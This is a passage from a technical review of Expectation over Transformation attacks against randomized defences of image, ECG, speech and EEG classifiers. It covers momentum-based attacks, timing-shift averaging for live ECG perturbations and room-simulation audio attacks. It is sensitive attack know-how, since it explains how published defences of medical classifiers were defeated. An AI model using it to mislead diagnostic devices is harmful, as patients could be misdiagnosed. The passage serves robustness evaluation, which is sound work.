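Gao and colleagues also found a case where EOT did better than plain PGD with the same number of gradients. The defence added Gaussian noise to every pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and took a majority vote. The targeted attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, plain PGD did well with enough steps. At 0.50, which is about 16 times the budget, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, while 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded on 34.8%. Both attacks used 1,000 gradients and the best step size the team had tried.

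The same ratio on an ECG with a budget of 10 microvolts would mean noise of about 160 microvolts. A network usually has to train on transformed inputs to stay accurate with that much noise, and Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes some of the protection the noise provides.

Gao and colleagues expect targeted attacks to benefit more from EOT, because they have to produce one particular label and may need a more precise gradient. This matters for ECG tests like the one by Han and colleagues, where the attack tried to get atrial fibrillation recordings classified as "normal".

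A short attack without averaging can badly overstate a network's robustness. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested networks that add random noise to their own weights or internal values. They trained all the networks on adversarial examples and compared each noisy network with an ordinary one. Under a ten-step attack with a budget of 4/255, the ordinary network kept 50.9% accuracy and one noisy version kept 60.6%, so the noise seemed to help. When the attack averaged over 25 draws per step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below the ordinary network's 50.9%.

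With five restarts, the attack with EOT used 1,250 gradients per image (5 restarts × 10 steps × 25 samples), and the attack without it used 50. Popovic and colleagues therefore showed that the short attack was too weak, but not that EOT was the only way to strengthen it. Ten large steps per restart leave little opportunity to average gradients across steps, and an attack with 250 smaller steps per restart might also have exposed the classifier's weakness.

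### A defence that basic EOT barely weakened

Sitawarin and colleagues tuned their own defence, which chose from 33 types of image transformation, to be as robust as possible. It kept 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette under basic EOT, but their improved attack reduced this to 6.3% with the same perturbation budget. Testing with basic EOT alone could easily have made the defence look successful.

One improvement was the loss described in the previous section, the gap between average logits, whose gradients varied less between draws.

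They also changed how the gradient travels back through the network. Each block of a residual network adds its output to its own input, so the gradient can return through the block or the *skip connection* around it. The *skip gradient method* halves the part that comes through the block. The resulting gradient is inexact but varied less between draws. After 800 steps with ten draws, this method lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 51.7%.

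The change of optimiser made the largest difference. Plain PGD forgets each gradient after one step, while an attack with *momentum* keeps a running total v of earlier directions:

$$v \leftarrow \mu v + \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

With μ = 0.9, a gradient loses a tenth of its remaining influence at each later step, so v is roughly ten times an average over the last ten steps. This averages over more draws without computing extra gradients. The best μ varied across settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues used *aggregated momentum*, which keeps several running totals with different values of μ and moves by their average.

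| Loss and gradient | Optimiser | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Improved loss with the skip gradient method | No momentum | 51% |
| Without the improved loss | Aggregated momentum | 23% |
| Improved loss with the skip gradient method | Aggregated momentum | 6.3% |

The improved attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off. With ten draws per step, that is over 10,000 gradients per image. Computing that many for each of the 1,000 ECGs in the earlier example would take about 28 hours.

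The benefit of the improved attack also depended on the defence. For a version trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, basic EOT reduced accuracy from 81.1% to 33.8%, and the improved attack reduced it only slightly further, to 29.9%.

This result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that averaging across steps can replace averaging within a step when the randomness is modest, since momentum is a more effective way to average across steps. But it shows that an evaluator can't treat 70% accuracy under basic EOT as a reliable estimate of robustness.

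### A plateau that wasn't the limit

Choosing m by increasing it until accuracy stops falling would not have worked on this defence. The table shows accuracy after 200 steps.

| Attack | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic EOT | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Cross-entropy of the average probability | 73.8% | 70.7% | 68.5% |
| Gap between average logits | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |
| Gap between average logits, with the skip gradient method | 66.9% | 62.6% | 59.6% |

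Accuracy under basic EOT stayed at about 75% as the number of draws increased, so an evaluator would have stopped at five draws and reported a figure almost 70 percentage points higher than the accuracy under the improved attack. The other attacks were still improving at 20 draws. Unlike basic EOT, they also kept the order of transformations fixed within a step, so the loss function explains only part of the difference.

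Adding steps was at least as effective as adding draws. For the strongest attack in the table, doubling the draws from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by 3 points. In a separate series with ten draws, going from 200 to 800 steps lowered it by 12 points, or about 6 points for each doubling of the computation.

Accuracy can also level off because the loss is too rough. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, point out that EOT gives a better estimate of the gradient at one point but no information about the points around it. If the loss rises and falls sharply over short distances, a step along an accurate gradient may still not improve the attack. Their attack averages the gradients at several nearby points, which it generates by adding small random noise to the perturbed image.

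Xiao and colleagues' discontinuous network shows the difference. It has no randomness, so every repeated gradient at a point is identical and a larger m changes nothing. On CIFAR-10, a version of this network kept 48.2% accuracy after 100 steps of PGD, and 30.7% with smoothing. A stronger attack could probably lower accuracy much further, since Gao and colleagues' 40,000-step attack succeeded on 98.4% of images, though the two teams may have trained their networks differently.

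For a random defence, Eustratiadis and colleagues take several draws at each nearby point, so ten points with ten draws each need 100 gradients per step. An evaluator can use fewer gradients by choosing a new nearby point for every draw, because averaging over both kinds of randomness doesn't require multiple draws at each point.

### Five, ten and twenty draws

*DRIFT* (2025) studies the number of draws more recently. For each run, its defence randomly picks one of four small trained filters to place in front of an image classifier. The filters are trained so that their gradients point in different directions. The table gives robust accuracy for one network under PGD with EOT.

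| Perturbation budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

As the number of draws m increased, accuracy nearly levelled off at the smallest budget but was still falling at the larger ones. An evaluator who chose m at a small budget and kept it for a large one would therefore overestimate robustness. The same applies to the defence's main results under EOT with BPDA, which used only five draws.

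Both attacks used the same number of steps, so the attack with 20 draws computed four times as many gradients as the attack with five. Some of its advantage may have come from this extra computation, and the study did not test five draws with four times as many steps.

Random sampling is also inefficient for a system with only four possible filters. If each filter is equally likely, five draws miss at least one filter in about 77% of steps, ten draws in 22%, and 20 draws in about 1%. An attacker who computes one gradient for each filter gets the exact average with a fifth of the computation that 20 random draws would need. The same method works for an ECG chain that chooses between eight fixed notch filters, for example. If the filters aren't equally likely, the attacker weights each gradient by the probability of its filter.

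### A rule for choosing m

When the system has too many possible draws to go through one by one, an evaluator can choose m as follows:

1. Fix the number of gradients per recording and divide it in different ways. A total of 3,000 allows 3,000 steps with one draw, 300 steps with ten or 100 steps with 30.
2. Try several step sizes for each division, including very small ones for m = 1. A step size that suits EOT-30 can make an attack with one draw look much weaker than it is.
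3. Take the division that lowers robust accuracy most and double its total, first by adding draws and then by adding steps. Continue until neither change makes a measurable difference.
4. Repeat the test with momentum and a different loss. If accuracy falls again, the earlier plateau was a limit of the attack, and the search has to continue.

The effect of using more draws can only be detected if it exceeds the variation between repeated tests. Sitawarin and colleagues reported two results for some attacks with 200 steps and ten draws, and the two differed by up to about 2.2 percentage points. A one-point drop after doubling the number of draws could therefore be due to that variation alone.

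At 3,000 gradients per recording, a pilot test on 100 ECGs would take about 50 minutes for each setting. With 100 recordings, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so only large differences between settings will be detectable. Using the same recordings throughout makes the comparison more precise, because every setting is tested on the same easy and difficult cases. The evaluator can then run the best few settings on the full test set and score them on new draws.

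All these measurements come from image classifiers, so they don't supply a standard m for ECG or EEG. A random gain may leave almost every gradient sign unchanged, while a random time shift can move a sharp QRS complex so far that the gradients from two draws barely overlap. Before the pilot, an evaluator can check this with little computation by taking gradients for a few dozen draws on some recordings and counting how often their signs agree.

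## Electrocardiograms: unknown timing and device filters

ECG researchers have used EOT mainly to handle unintended randomness. An attacker who adds a perturbation to a live heart signal can't know exactly when the device will start recording, so the perturbation may fall anywhere relative to the heartbeats. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) treated this unknown offset as a random transformation and averaged over it, much as Athalye and colleagues had averaged over camera angles. Chen, Huang and colleagues did not attack a random defence, because they considered the question of such defences settled by *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

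### A perturbation with an unknown offset

Chen and colleagues studied two threat models. In the first, the attacker edits a stored recording. In the second, the attacker adds a perturbation to the live signal before the device filters it, at an offset the attacker doesn't control. The attacker has to prepare this perturbation from other recordings because the target recording doesn't exist yet. The team had no equipment for a physical test, so they simulated these conditions on stored ECGs.

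For the second threat model, they solved

$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[D(t(x'), t(x))\right] + c\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[-\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\right], \qquad x' = x + h(p),$$

where x is the original recording, p is the perturbation before filtering, y\* is the attacker's chosen label, D is a distance and c sets the balance between the two terms. This is Athalye and colleagues' objective with the signs reversed and the weight on the other term. Chen and colleagues added a constraint with two limits:

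$$\epsilon_1 < \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[D(t(x'), t(x))\right] < \epsilon_2.$$

Only the time shift t is random. The function h is a fixed filter that converts the perturbation to the frequency domain, sets everything below 0.05 Hz and at 50 and 60 Hz to zero, and converts the result back. ECG devices commonly remove these frequencies because they contain slow drift and mains interference. Since h is the same in every run, the attack doesn't need to average over it, and the gradient passes back through it as through any other linear filter. The attack therefore uses EOT only over random time shifts.

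Taken literally, the formula shifts x′, the recording and perturbation together, which would leave their alignment unchanged. The paper describes and tests shifting only the perturbation, so the intended network input is presumably x + t(h(p)). If the part of the perturbation that runs off one end reappears at the other, shifting doesn't change the perturbation's energy. In that case, with an energy-based distance, only the second expectation depends on the timing.

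### Why a small perturbation isn't enough

Unknown timing is a severe restriction when the perturbation is small. As with the EEG attacks, a small perturbation p changes the classifier's score by about gᵀp, where g is now the gradient of the score at the network input. Write T_s for a shift by s samples, and suppose that all n offsets are equally likely and the perturbation wraps around. Every sample of p then meets every entry of g equally often, so the average change is

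$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1} g^{\top}T_s\,p = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_j g_j\right)\left(\sum_j p_j\right).$$

The filter h removes any constant offset, so the samples of p add up to zero and the average change in score across all timing offsets is also zero. For example, if a recording has four samples with slopes of 4, 1, 1 and 2, and the perturbation is 1, −1, 0 and 0, the four possible timing offsets change the score by 3, 0, −1 and −2, so the perturbation helps the attacker at only one of them.

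A perturbation that works at every offset has to be large enough that this straight-line approximation fails. Convolutional networks make such a perturbation possible because they apply the same pattern detectors along the whole recording, so a shape that looks like part of an abnormal rhythm can affect the label wherever it appears.

The same calculation shows that the exact EOT gradient is zero if the attack starts from no perturbation. A random starting point avoids this, as does using a small sample of shifts, because their average gradient will rarely be exactly zero.

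### Almost every attack succeeded

Chen and colleagues attacked a 34-layer network trained on PhysioNet 2017, the four-class competition dataset of Clifford and colleagues. They used only recordings that the network had classified correctly. For each of the 12 pairs of original and target labels, they made ten perturbations, each 9,000 samples long and made from a single recording.

They then tried the perturbations on 100 randomly chosen recordings from the original class, at 200 random shifts. Before adding a perturbation, they passed it through either h or a more conventional high-pass filter at 0.05 Hz combined with notch filters at 50 and 60 Hz. If they tested every perturbation on every recording at 200 shifts, each percentage in the table summarises 200,000 trials. The first figure in each cell is for h and the second is for the conventional filters.

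| Original label | Target: atrial fibrillation | Target: normal | Target: other rhythm | Target: noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | – | 99.97% / 99.96% | 99.82% / 99.86% | 100% / 100% |
| Normal | 100% / 100% | – | 100% / 100% | 99.83% / 99.75% |
| Other rhythm | 100% / 100% | 99.76% / 99.73% | – | 100% / 100% |
| Noisy | 100% / 100% | 97.63% / 97.45% | 98.70% / 98.76% | – |

The lowest rate, 97.45%, was for making a noisy recording look normal, perhaps because adding something to a noisy signal rarely makes it look clean. These averages can hide a weak perturbation. For example, nine perturbations that always worked and one that worked 74.5% of the time would average 97.45%.

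When Chen and colleagues shortened the perturbation in steps from 30 seconds to 5, the success rate fell considerably for most pairs of original and target classes. When the target was "other rhythm", however, it fell slowly or hardly at all for all three original classes. They suggest that this class is easier to reach because it covers so many different rhythms.

Among the remaining targets, the rate fell most slowly for atrial fibrillation. The paper's explanation is that the network may label a whole recording as atrial fibrillation if one part of it looks like it. This fits the argument about timing, since an attack that needs only one convincing segment doesn't have to control the rest of the recording.

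### How much did EOT contribute?

Chen and colleagues don't report an attack made without random shifts, so we can't tell from their experiment how much averaging over the shifts helped. They also don't give the range of shifts, the number of shifts averaged at each step, or the values of ε₁ and ε₂.

A perturbation budget normally sets only a maximum, and an attack that succeeds with a smaller perturbation is a stronger result. Chen and colleagues also set a minimum, ε₁, so that the perturbation would be large enough to work under most shifts and on other recordings of the same class. A minimum is not a problem in a robustness test if the maximum, ε₂, is known. Without ε₂, the success rates refer to a perturbation of unknown size and can't be converted into robust accuracy at a stated budget.

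The size of the perturbations alone might explain much of the attack's success. Each perturbation came from one recording, without averaging over recordings, yet worked on nearly all the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the lower limit. A perturbation large enough to work on a different person's ECG might also work at a different offset without any averaging.

The opposite explanation is also plausible. Heartbeats fall at different times in different recordings, so optimizing the perturbations over many offsets may be why they worked on other people. Timing can matter, as the late-starting EEG perturbation of Zhang and colleagues shows.

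A fairly simple comparison could separate these explanations. The evaluator would optimise one perturbation at a fixed offset and another over random offsets, using the same size limit, filter and number of gradients, then test both at new offsets. The evaluator should also test random noise of the same size and frequency content. This control matters most when the target label is "noisy", because any large enough disturbance might get that label.

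The first threat model doesn't provide the missing comparison, because its attacks minimised the visible change without a lower limit. So although they also succeeded almost every time, unknown timing may still make attacks harder. They measured visibility by the variance of the differences between neighbouring samples of the perturbation, which is small when the perturbation is smooth. Three cardiologists gave these altered recordings the same labels as the originals. Chen and colleagues ran no such study for the second threat model, so a doctor might notice the larger perturbations.

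### A mild test of filtering

We can conclude less from the similar results for the two filters than it might seem, because neither filter removes many frequencies. A 30-second recording at 300 samples per second is a sum of components at 4,501 frequencies, spaced 1/30 Hz apart from 0 Hz (a constant offset) to 150 Hz. Only the constant offset and the component at 0.033 Hz lie below 0.05 Hz. Chen and colleagues don't state how wide a band h removes around 50 and 60 Hz. If it removes only 50 Hz and 60 Hz themselves, the attacker loses four of the 4,501 frequencies in total.

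The device that made the competition recordings filtered much more heavily, keeping only 0.5 to 40 Hz. A perturbation added at its electrodes would have lost everything outside that band, while the simulated filters let through most of the range up to 150 Hz. This mismatch did not affect the network's inputs, because the perturbations were added after the device had filtered the recordings.

The attack may still work through a narrower filter, especially if the attacker includes that filter in the optimisation. How far the published success rates would fall depends on how much of the perturbations' effect came from frequencies outside 0.5–40 Hz, which the paper does not report.

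### From simulation to a volunteer

In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) optimised a perturbation shorter than a heartbeat and tried it on a real measurement. Their target network assigns each heartbeat to one of five classes and was 93.4% accurate on its test data.

The objective averages over heartbeats of all classes and over random positions within the beat, so the perturbation is meant to be universal and shift-tolerant. Unlike the formula in *ECGadv*, the objective explicitly shifts the perturbation rather than the heartbeat. A fixed penalty discourages frequencies that the system's filter would remove, here those outside 0.5 to 50 Hz.

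In simulation, the perturbation for one kind of premature beat succeeded 65.4% of the time, and the one for another kind succeeded 56.2% of the time. These rates reflect thresholds the team chose, because their procedure kept reducing the perturbation's maximum height as long as the success rate stayed above a threshold. The threshold was 65% for the first target, and the team lowered it for the second because the perturbation would otherwise have stayed too large. The maximum heights are therefore more informative than the success rates. On a scale where each heartbeat runs from 0 to 1, they were 0.19 for the first target and 0.40 for the second.

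This makes the results hard to compare with the 97% to 100% success rates of Chen and colleagues. One team accepted a moderate success rate in exchange for a smaller perturbation, while the other set a minimum size. The teams also attacked different networks, and a perturbation that covers part of one heartbeat can change less of the signal than one that covers 30 seconds.

For the physical test, Ono and colleagues added the perturbation to a healthy volunteer's ECG during the measurement. They ran ten two-minute trials for each target, with 40 attempts per trial. On average, about five extra beats per trial received the first target label and about three received the second. That is 8% to 12% of attempts, compared with 56% to 65% in simulation.

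The word "extra" matters for the first target because the network also made mistakes without an attack. It gave the target label to an average of 11.6 of the volunteer's normal beats in the control trials and 16.4 in the attacked trials. Errors that gave a beat any label other than the attacker's chosen one did not count as successes.

Unknown timing probably didn't cause the drop. In the physical test, the team timed the perturbations to the volunteer's heartbeat, which made timing easier than in the simulation, where the positions were random. The result therefore doesn't show whether EOT can handle unknown timing on a live signal.

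Ono and colleagues point instead to electrical noise and to errors in fitting the perturbation to beats of varying length. A perturbation that lands on a tall peak can also change the overall height of the beat. The simulated transformation distribution included position but not noise or length errors, so a perturbation that tolerated shifts would not necessarily tolerate other disturbances. The distribution for the 3D-printed turtle, by contrast, included camera noise and printing errors.

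The change of person and sensor may also have contributed. The training and test beats in the simulation came from the same public database, but the volunteer's did not. One volunteer is too few to show how typical the result was.

The gap is a good reason not to read a simulated success rate as the probability of a successful attack on a device. An attacker might also exceed 12%, since Ono and colleagues identify several weaknesses in their own attack. They also acknowledge that a specialist looking at the ECG would probably become suspicious. A journal version dated January 2026 has since appeared, which Waseda University announced in *A paper got accepted!* under the title *Adversarial Beats*.

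### Smoothing with several kernels

The smooth perturbations of Han and colleagues also involve an average, which makes them easy to mistake for EOT. In place of a perturbation added directly to the recording, they optimised

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} K_i\,p,$$

where each K_i smooths p with weights that follow a Gaussian curve. The five kernels are 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples wide, or about 17 to 63 milliseconds at 300 samples per second.

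The attack started from the result of ordinary PGD and took 40 more PGD steps on p. The limit applies to p, and the smoothed perturbation also stays within it because a weighted average can't exceed its largest input. Two clinical specialists compared 250 pairs of original and altered recordings and, on average, judged that both recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 pairs.

All five kernels act in every run. Because smoothing is linear, they are equivalent to one kernel, K̄ = (K₁ + … + K₅)/5. If p is a single spike, K̄ always spreads it over 19 samples and leaves about 17% of its height in the middle. Nothing is random, and the attack computes one loss for one altered recording. EOT over a random choice among the same kernels would average five losses:

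$$L\left(f\left(x + \tfrac{1}{5}\textstyle\sum_i K_i\,p\right), y\right) \quad \text{against} \quad \tfrac{1}{5}\textstyle\sum_i L\left(f(x + K_i\,p), y\right).$$

Suppose, for example, that there are two kernels and the label changes only if the smoothed perturbation reaches a height of 1. The narrow kernel gives a height of 1.6 and the wide one 0.2. The average of the two smoothed perturbations is at most 0.9 high, so it never changes the label, but a system that picked one kernel at random would misclassify the signal half the time. Han and colleagues had no reason to consider such a system, since they wanted a plausible waveform rather than a perturbation that tolerates random smoothing.

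Smoothing may still make a perturbation somewhat more tolerant of small timing errors, because it reduces the high frequencies that a short delay disrupts most. A sine wave of frequency f that arrives τ seconds late has a correlation of cos(2πfτ) with the original. For a delay of 10 milliseconds, the correlation is 0.95 at 5 Hz, 0.59 at 15 Hz and −0.81 at 40 Hz. But if the offset can be anywhere in a heartbeat, even a 5 Hz perturbation is unreliable, since a delay of 100 milliseconds inverts it.

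ECG research still uses smooth perturbations as a reference point. The defence paper *CPR* (2025) calls them a severe threat because they mimic the heart's own waveforms. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025), which studies children with congenital heart disease, uses the same kind of Gaussian smoothing but perturbs a compressed representation of the ECG. A decoder then converts this back into a signal, which is meant to keep the waveform realistic.

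### Recent attacks average over something else

The universal perturbation of Jia and Liao has more in common with EOT because its objective is an expectation, but the expectation is over recordings and their labels, as in the earlier formula for universal perturbations. The perturbation must stay within 0.1 millivolts on some leads and 0.2 on others, which is 10 to 20 times the 10-microvolt limit they found too small. At every step, the attack applies a fixed low-pass filter and a fixed 50-millisecond smoothing window to the gradient. The objective contains no random shift, filter or noise, so this is a universal attack without EOT.

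Smoothing the gradient is nevertheless close to EOT in one special case. If the timing errors are so short that the gradient at the network input hardly changes between them, averaging over the errors gives the same gradient smeared out in time:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[T_s^{\top} g\right] = k * g,$$

where k is the distribution of the shifts, reversed in time, and \* means convolution. A 50-millisecond smoothing window then acts much like random shifts of up to about 25 milliseconds either way. Jia and Liao mention that image researchers have smoothed gradients to make attacks tolerate shifts, but they use smoothing to keep the waveform plausible. They report no test with a shifted perturbation.

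Their results are more useful on fixed filters. They compared their attack with an established universal method that computes a perturbation first and filters it afterwards. Both methods had the same limits on height, smoothness and frequency.

| Test data | Network | Success when filtering came afterwards | Success when filtering was part of the optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | Original convolutional network | 80.27% | 82.46% |
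| Same dataset | Residual network | 16.60% | 58.09% |
| Same dataset | Convolution and transformer hybrid | 34.78% | 30.95% |
| CPSC2018 | Convolutional network | 25.26% | 29.20% |
| Chapman-Shaoxing | Convolutional network | 31.12% | 35.38% |

Accounting for the filter during optimisation should help, as in the earlier notch-filter example. But on the original network the difference was only about two percentage points, and on the hybrid network the older method did better. The large gain on the residual network is hard to attribute to filtering alone because the two attacks also use different optimisation methods.

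About 90% of the successful attacks made the network label the recording as a heart attack, although Jia and Liao had not chosen a target label. The perturbation raised a part of the waveform that also rises in some heart attacks. This changed what the recording appears to show medically, so a doctor might agree with the new label. These successes are therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the network than errors on recordings that still look normal.

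*ConformalShift* (2026) attacks the timing of an ECG monitor by reordering genuine heartbeat events, searching for a damaging order within limits on how far an event may move. Because the attacker chooses the timing, there is no unknown shift to average over, as there is in *ECGadv*, where the attacker does not control the timing. For each target, the evaluation also tests 128 random orders under the same limits, an unoptimised comparison that the shift experiments of Chen and colleagues lack.

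## Brain signals, speech and other time series

A sound file that misleads a speech recogniser usually fails when played through a loudspeaker, because the room adds echoes and the microphone adds noise. From 2018 onwards, speech researchers addressed this by averaging over simulated conditions, as *ECGadv* did for unknown timing, and some then tested the resulting audio in a real room. The recognisers they attacked are now old, so the success rates are only of historical interest, but the experiments still show which parts of the method mattered.

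### Averaging over rooms

An *impulse response* is the sound a microphone picks up after a single sharp click in a room. Convolving a clip with an impulse response adds that room's echoes to the clip. Convolution is a linear filter, so sampling a new room means sampling a new filter.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, attacked DeepSpeech, a recogniser built on a recurrent neural network. They solved

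$$\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{h,w}\left[L\left(f\left(C_h(x + \mathrm{filt}(v)) + w\right),\, y^*\right)\right] + \lambda\|v\|,$$

where x is a music clip, v is the perturbation and y\* is the phrase that the recogniser should transcribe. C_h convolves the altered clip with an impulse response h from a collection of 615 recorded ones, and w is white Gaussian noise. The function filt is the same in every run and keeps only 1,000 to 4,000 Hz. Yakura and Sakuma estimated the expectation from a fixed number of randomly chosen impulse responses, but they don't report how many.

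They used two four-second clips and three short phrases, and played each altered clip ten times through a loudspeaker and ten times by radio broadcast. For all six pairs of clip and phrase, they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target phrase all 20 times. The perturbation's power ranged from about 5% to 95% of the music's power. In a listening test, 32% to 56% of participants noticed something abnormal, but none heard the target phrase.

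The perfect scores are probably somewhat too high. For each pair, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions and reported the one with the smallest perturbation among those that never failed. A version that worked 90% of the time would have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing all 20 trials, so a few slightly unreliable versions could easily have passed. Playing the chosen version again would have given a fairer estimate.

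They also left out parts of the model in turn for the phrase "hello world". The table gives the power of the perturbation that worked in the room relative to the power of the music.

| Parts included in the optimisation | Cello clip | Pop song |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, echoes and noise | 12% | 7% |
| Filter and noise | 263% | 240% |
| Filter and echoes | No success | No success |
| Any one part alone | No success | No success |

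Without the echoes, the attack needed more than 20 times as much power. Without the noise, it failed, even though it still averaged over recorded rooms. These results come from only one phrase and two clips, but they support Ono and colleagues' view that electrical noise weakened their attack on a volunteer's ECG.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) described their sampling more fully in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, but tested only in simulation. They attacked Lingvo, a network that transcribes whole sentences. A simulator computed each room's echoes from its dimensions, reverberation time and the positions of the source and microphone. The team drew 1,000 rooms for the attack and another 100 for the test.

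Each of the 6,000 gradient steps used one random room, so this was EOT-1. In the new rooms, Lingvo transcribed the altered clips exactly as the attacker's sentence 63% of the time. Attacks that ignored the rooms never succeeded there. An exact match is a strict criterion, since Lingvo transcribed even unaltered speech perfectly only 31% of the time in the same rooms. The result fits Gao and colleagues' later finding that an attack can average across steps instead of within them.

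During the last 4,000 steps, Qin and colleagues counted a perturbation as successful only if it worked in all ten rooms of a fresh random set. The attack later worked only 63% of the time, which may be partly because perturbations could pass this check by chance. A perturbation that works in 70% of rooms would pass about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), and therefore many times over thousands of steps. Some overfitting to the 1,000 rooms may also have contributed.

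A further stage hid the perturbation under louder sounds at nearby frequencies, which lowered the success rate to about 50%. Still, 83% of listeners heard noise in the altered clips, compared with 6% for the originals. Qin and colleagues applied the hiding rule to the clip before adding the echoes, because a room changes the clip and the perturbation at each frequency by roughly the same factor. The same applies to a fixed filter on a biosignal. If the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's amplitude at 10 Hz before the filter, it has a tenth afterwards.

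Later work still used random rooms but returned to physical tests. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) reports attacks that worked in different rooms without any knowledge of the room and without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. The attacks targeted Kaldi, which combines a neural network with older statistical methods. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) also samples impulse responses at random, and reports that another team had reached distances of up to six metres.

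In these attacks, unlike the one in *ECGadv*, the loudspeaker plays the music and the perturbation together, so the room transforms both and they stay aligned. A perturbation added to a live heart or brain signal can be out of time with it, and the speech results don't cover this problem. They are more relevant to a stored recording that already contains the perturbation and later passes through a random filter, because the filter also transforms both together.

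### Random defences for speech

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, used EOT to test a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the recording, may clean it with a speech-enhancement filter, and combines the transcriptions from several noisy runs. The transformation distribution is therefore the defence's own noise. At each step, the attack averaged 16 gradients and treated the enhancement filter as the identity. An untargeted attack took 50 steps, or 800 gradients per recording.

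Olivier and Raj report that an attacker needed perturbations ten times as large to produce even part of a target sentence. Under untargeted attacks of equal size, the share of wrong words improved by 30% to 50% compared with the undefended system. These figures may overstate the strength of the defence. The identity function is a rougher substitute for an enhancement filter than for rounding, because the filter is meant to change the signal. The attack also averaged gradients from single runs, while the system combined several transcriptions.

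Olivier and Raj combined the transcripts from repeated noisy runs by voting on each word. A majority vote over whole sentences was of little use because, at a noise level that their most stable models could handle, 100 runs typically gave 100 different sentences. With the stronger of two noise levels, one recogniser got 63% of words wrong in a single run. After retraining on noisy speech and voting over 16 runs, it got 12% wrong, compared with 9.7% for the original recogniser without noise.

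An ECG monitor that labels every heartbeat would need a similar rule. With five possible labels, a 40-beat recording has 5⁴⁰ possible label sequences (about 9 × 10²⁷), so two noisy runs may rarely agree on the whole recording. The designer could take a vote across runs for each beat, but an evaluator would then have to decide whether one wrong beat counts as a successful attack.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested random defences for systems that identify who is talking. One defence adds random noise. Another, called *feature compression*, is applied after the system has converted short slices of the recording, called frames, into acoustic features. It groups the frames with k-means clustering, which starts from randomly chosen frames, and replaces each group with its average.

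On a ten-speaker recognition system, adding noise kept accuracy at 81% under a PGD-100 attack that ignored the noise, compared with 0% for the undefended system, but white-box attacks with EOT overcame this defence. Further tests used networks that the team had trained on adversarial examples to recognise 251 speakers, with ε = 0.002. In the next table, the initial test used 50 draws per step for the random defences. The tuned test used a random sample of 1,000 recordings and the most damaging settings the team found.

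| Defence | No attack | Initial PGD-100 test | Tuned PGD-100 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 95.7% | 53.8% | 47.0% |
| With added noise | 95.6% | 59.2% | Not reported |
| With feature compression | 97.8% | 85.5% | 60.6% |

Feature compression seemed to add 32 percentage points in the initial test but only 14 after the attack was tuned. The tuned attack used 275 draws per step and a step size of ε/20 instead of ε/5. For added noise, accuracy stopped falling at about 50 draws. The 16 draws in Olivier and Raj's test may therefore have been too few, though the systems and noise levels differed.

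The remaining 14 points could shrink too. Once k-means has sorted the frames, the gradient reflects how a perturbation changes each group's average, but not how it might move a frame into another group. The same limitation applies to a preprocessing chain with a beat detector. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also didn't try EOT with momentum or with the loss computed on the averaged scores, the kinds of change that broke Sitawarin and colleagues' image defence.

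They tried a tailored attack that repeated each frame several times so that the clustering would return the original frames. It recovered almost the same frames but in a different order, and EOT worked better. They count it as a further benefit that the attack needs 27,500 gradients per recording, compared with 100 without the compression. As with the image defences, the extra computation makes the system slower to test but doesn't make it more robust.

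Chen, Zhao and colleagues also found that BPDA can fail on audio. When it used the identity function as a substitute for the preprocessing in the backward pass, the attack got past rounding and variable-bit-rate compression, but not constant-bit-rate compression. The constant-rate versions were much further from the identity, and the researchers suggest aligning the compressed and original recordings in time before passing the gradient back. A wearable device that compresses an ECG before sending it to a phone could cause the same problem, even if its preprocessing isn't random.

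### Three kinds of variation in EEG

Many brain-computer interfaces detect a response at a fixed delay after a stimulus, so a perturbation has to start at the right moment. The EEGNet perturbations that Zhang and Wu found for rare images were mostly between 3 and 5 Hz. By the cosine formula in the previous section, a 4 Hz wave that arrives 50 milliseconds late has a correlation of 0.31 with the intended wave, and one that arrives 125 milliseconds late is upside down. Timing should matter less for a classifier that measures only the strength of each frequency, because delaying a long sine wave doesn't change its power.

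Expectation over transformation (EOT) could handle an unknown onset by drawing a random delay in each run. The attacker would need a realistic range of delays, since a perturbation that has to work at any moment may need a much larger budget than one that only has to tolerate a delay of 20 milliseconds.

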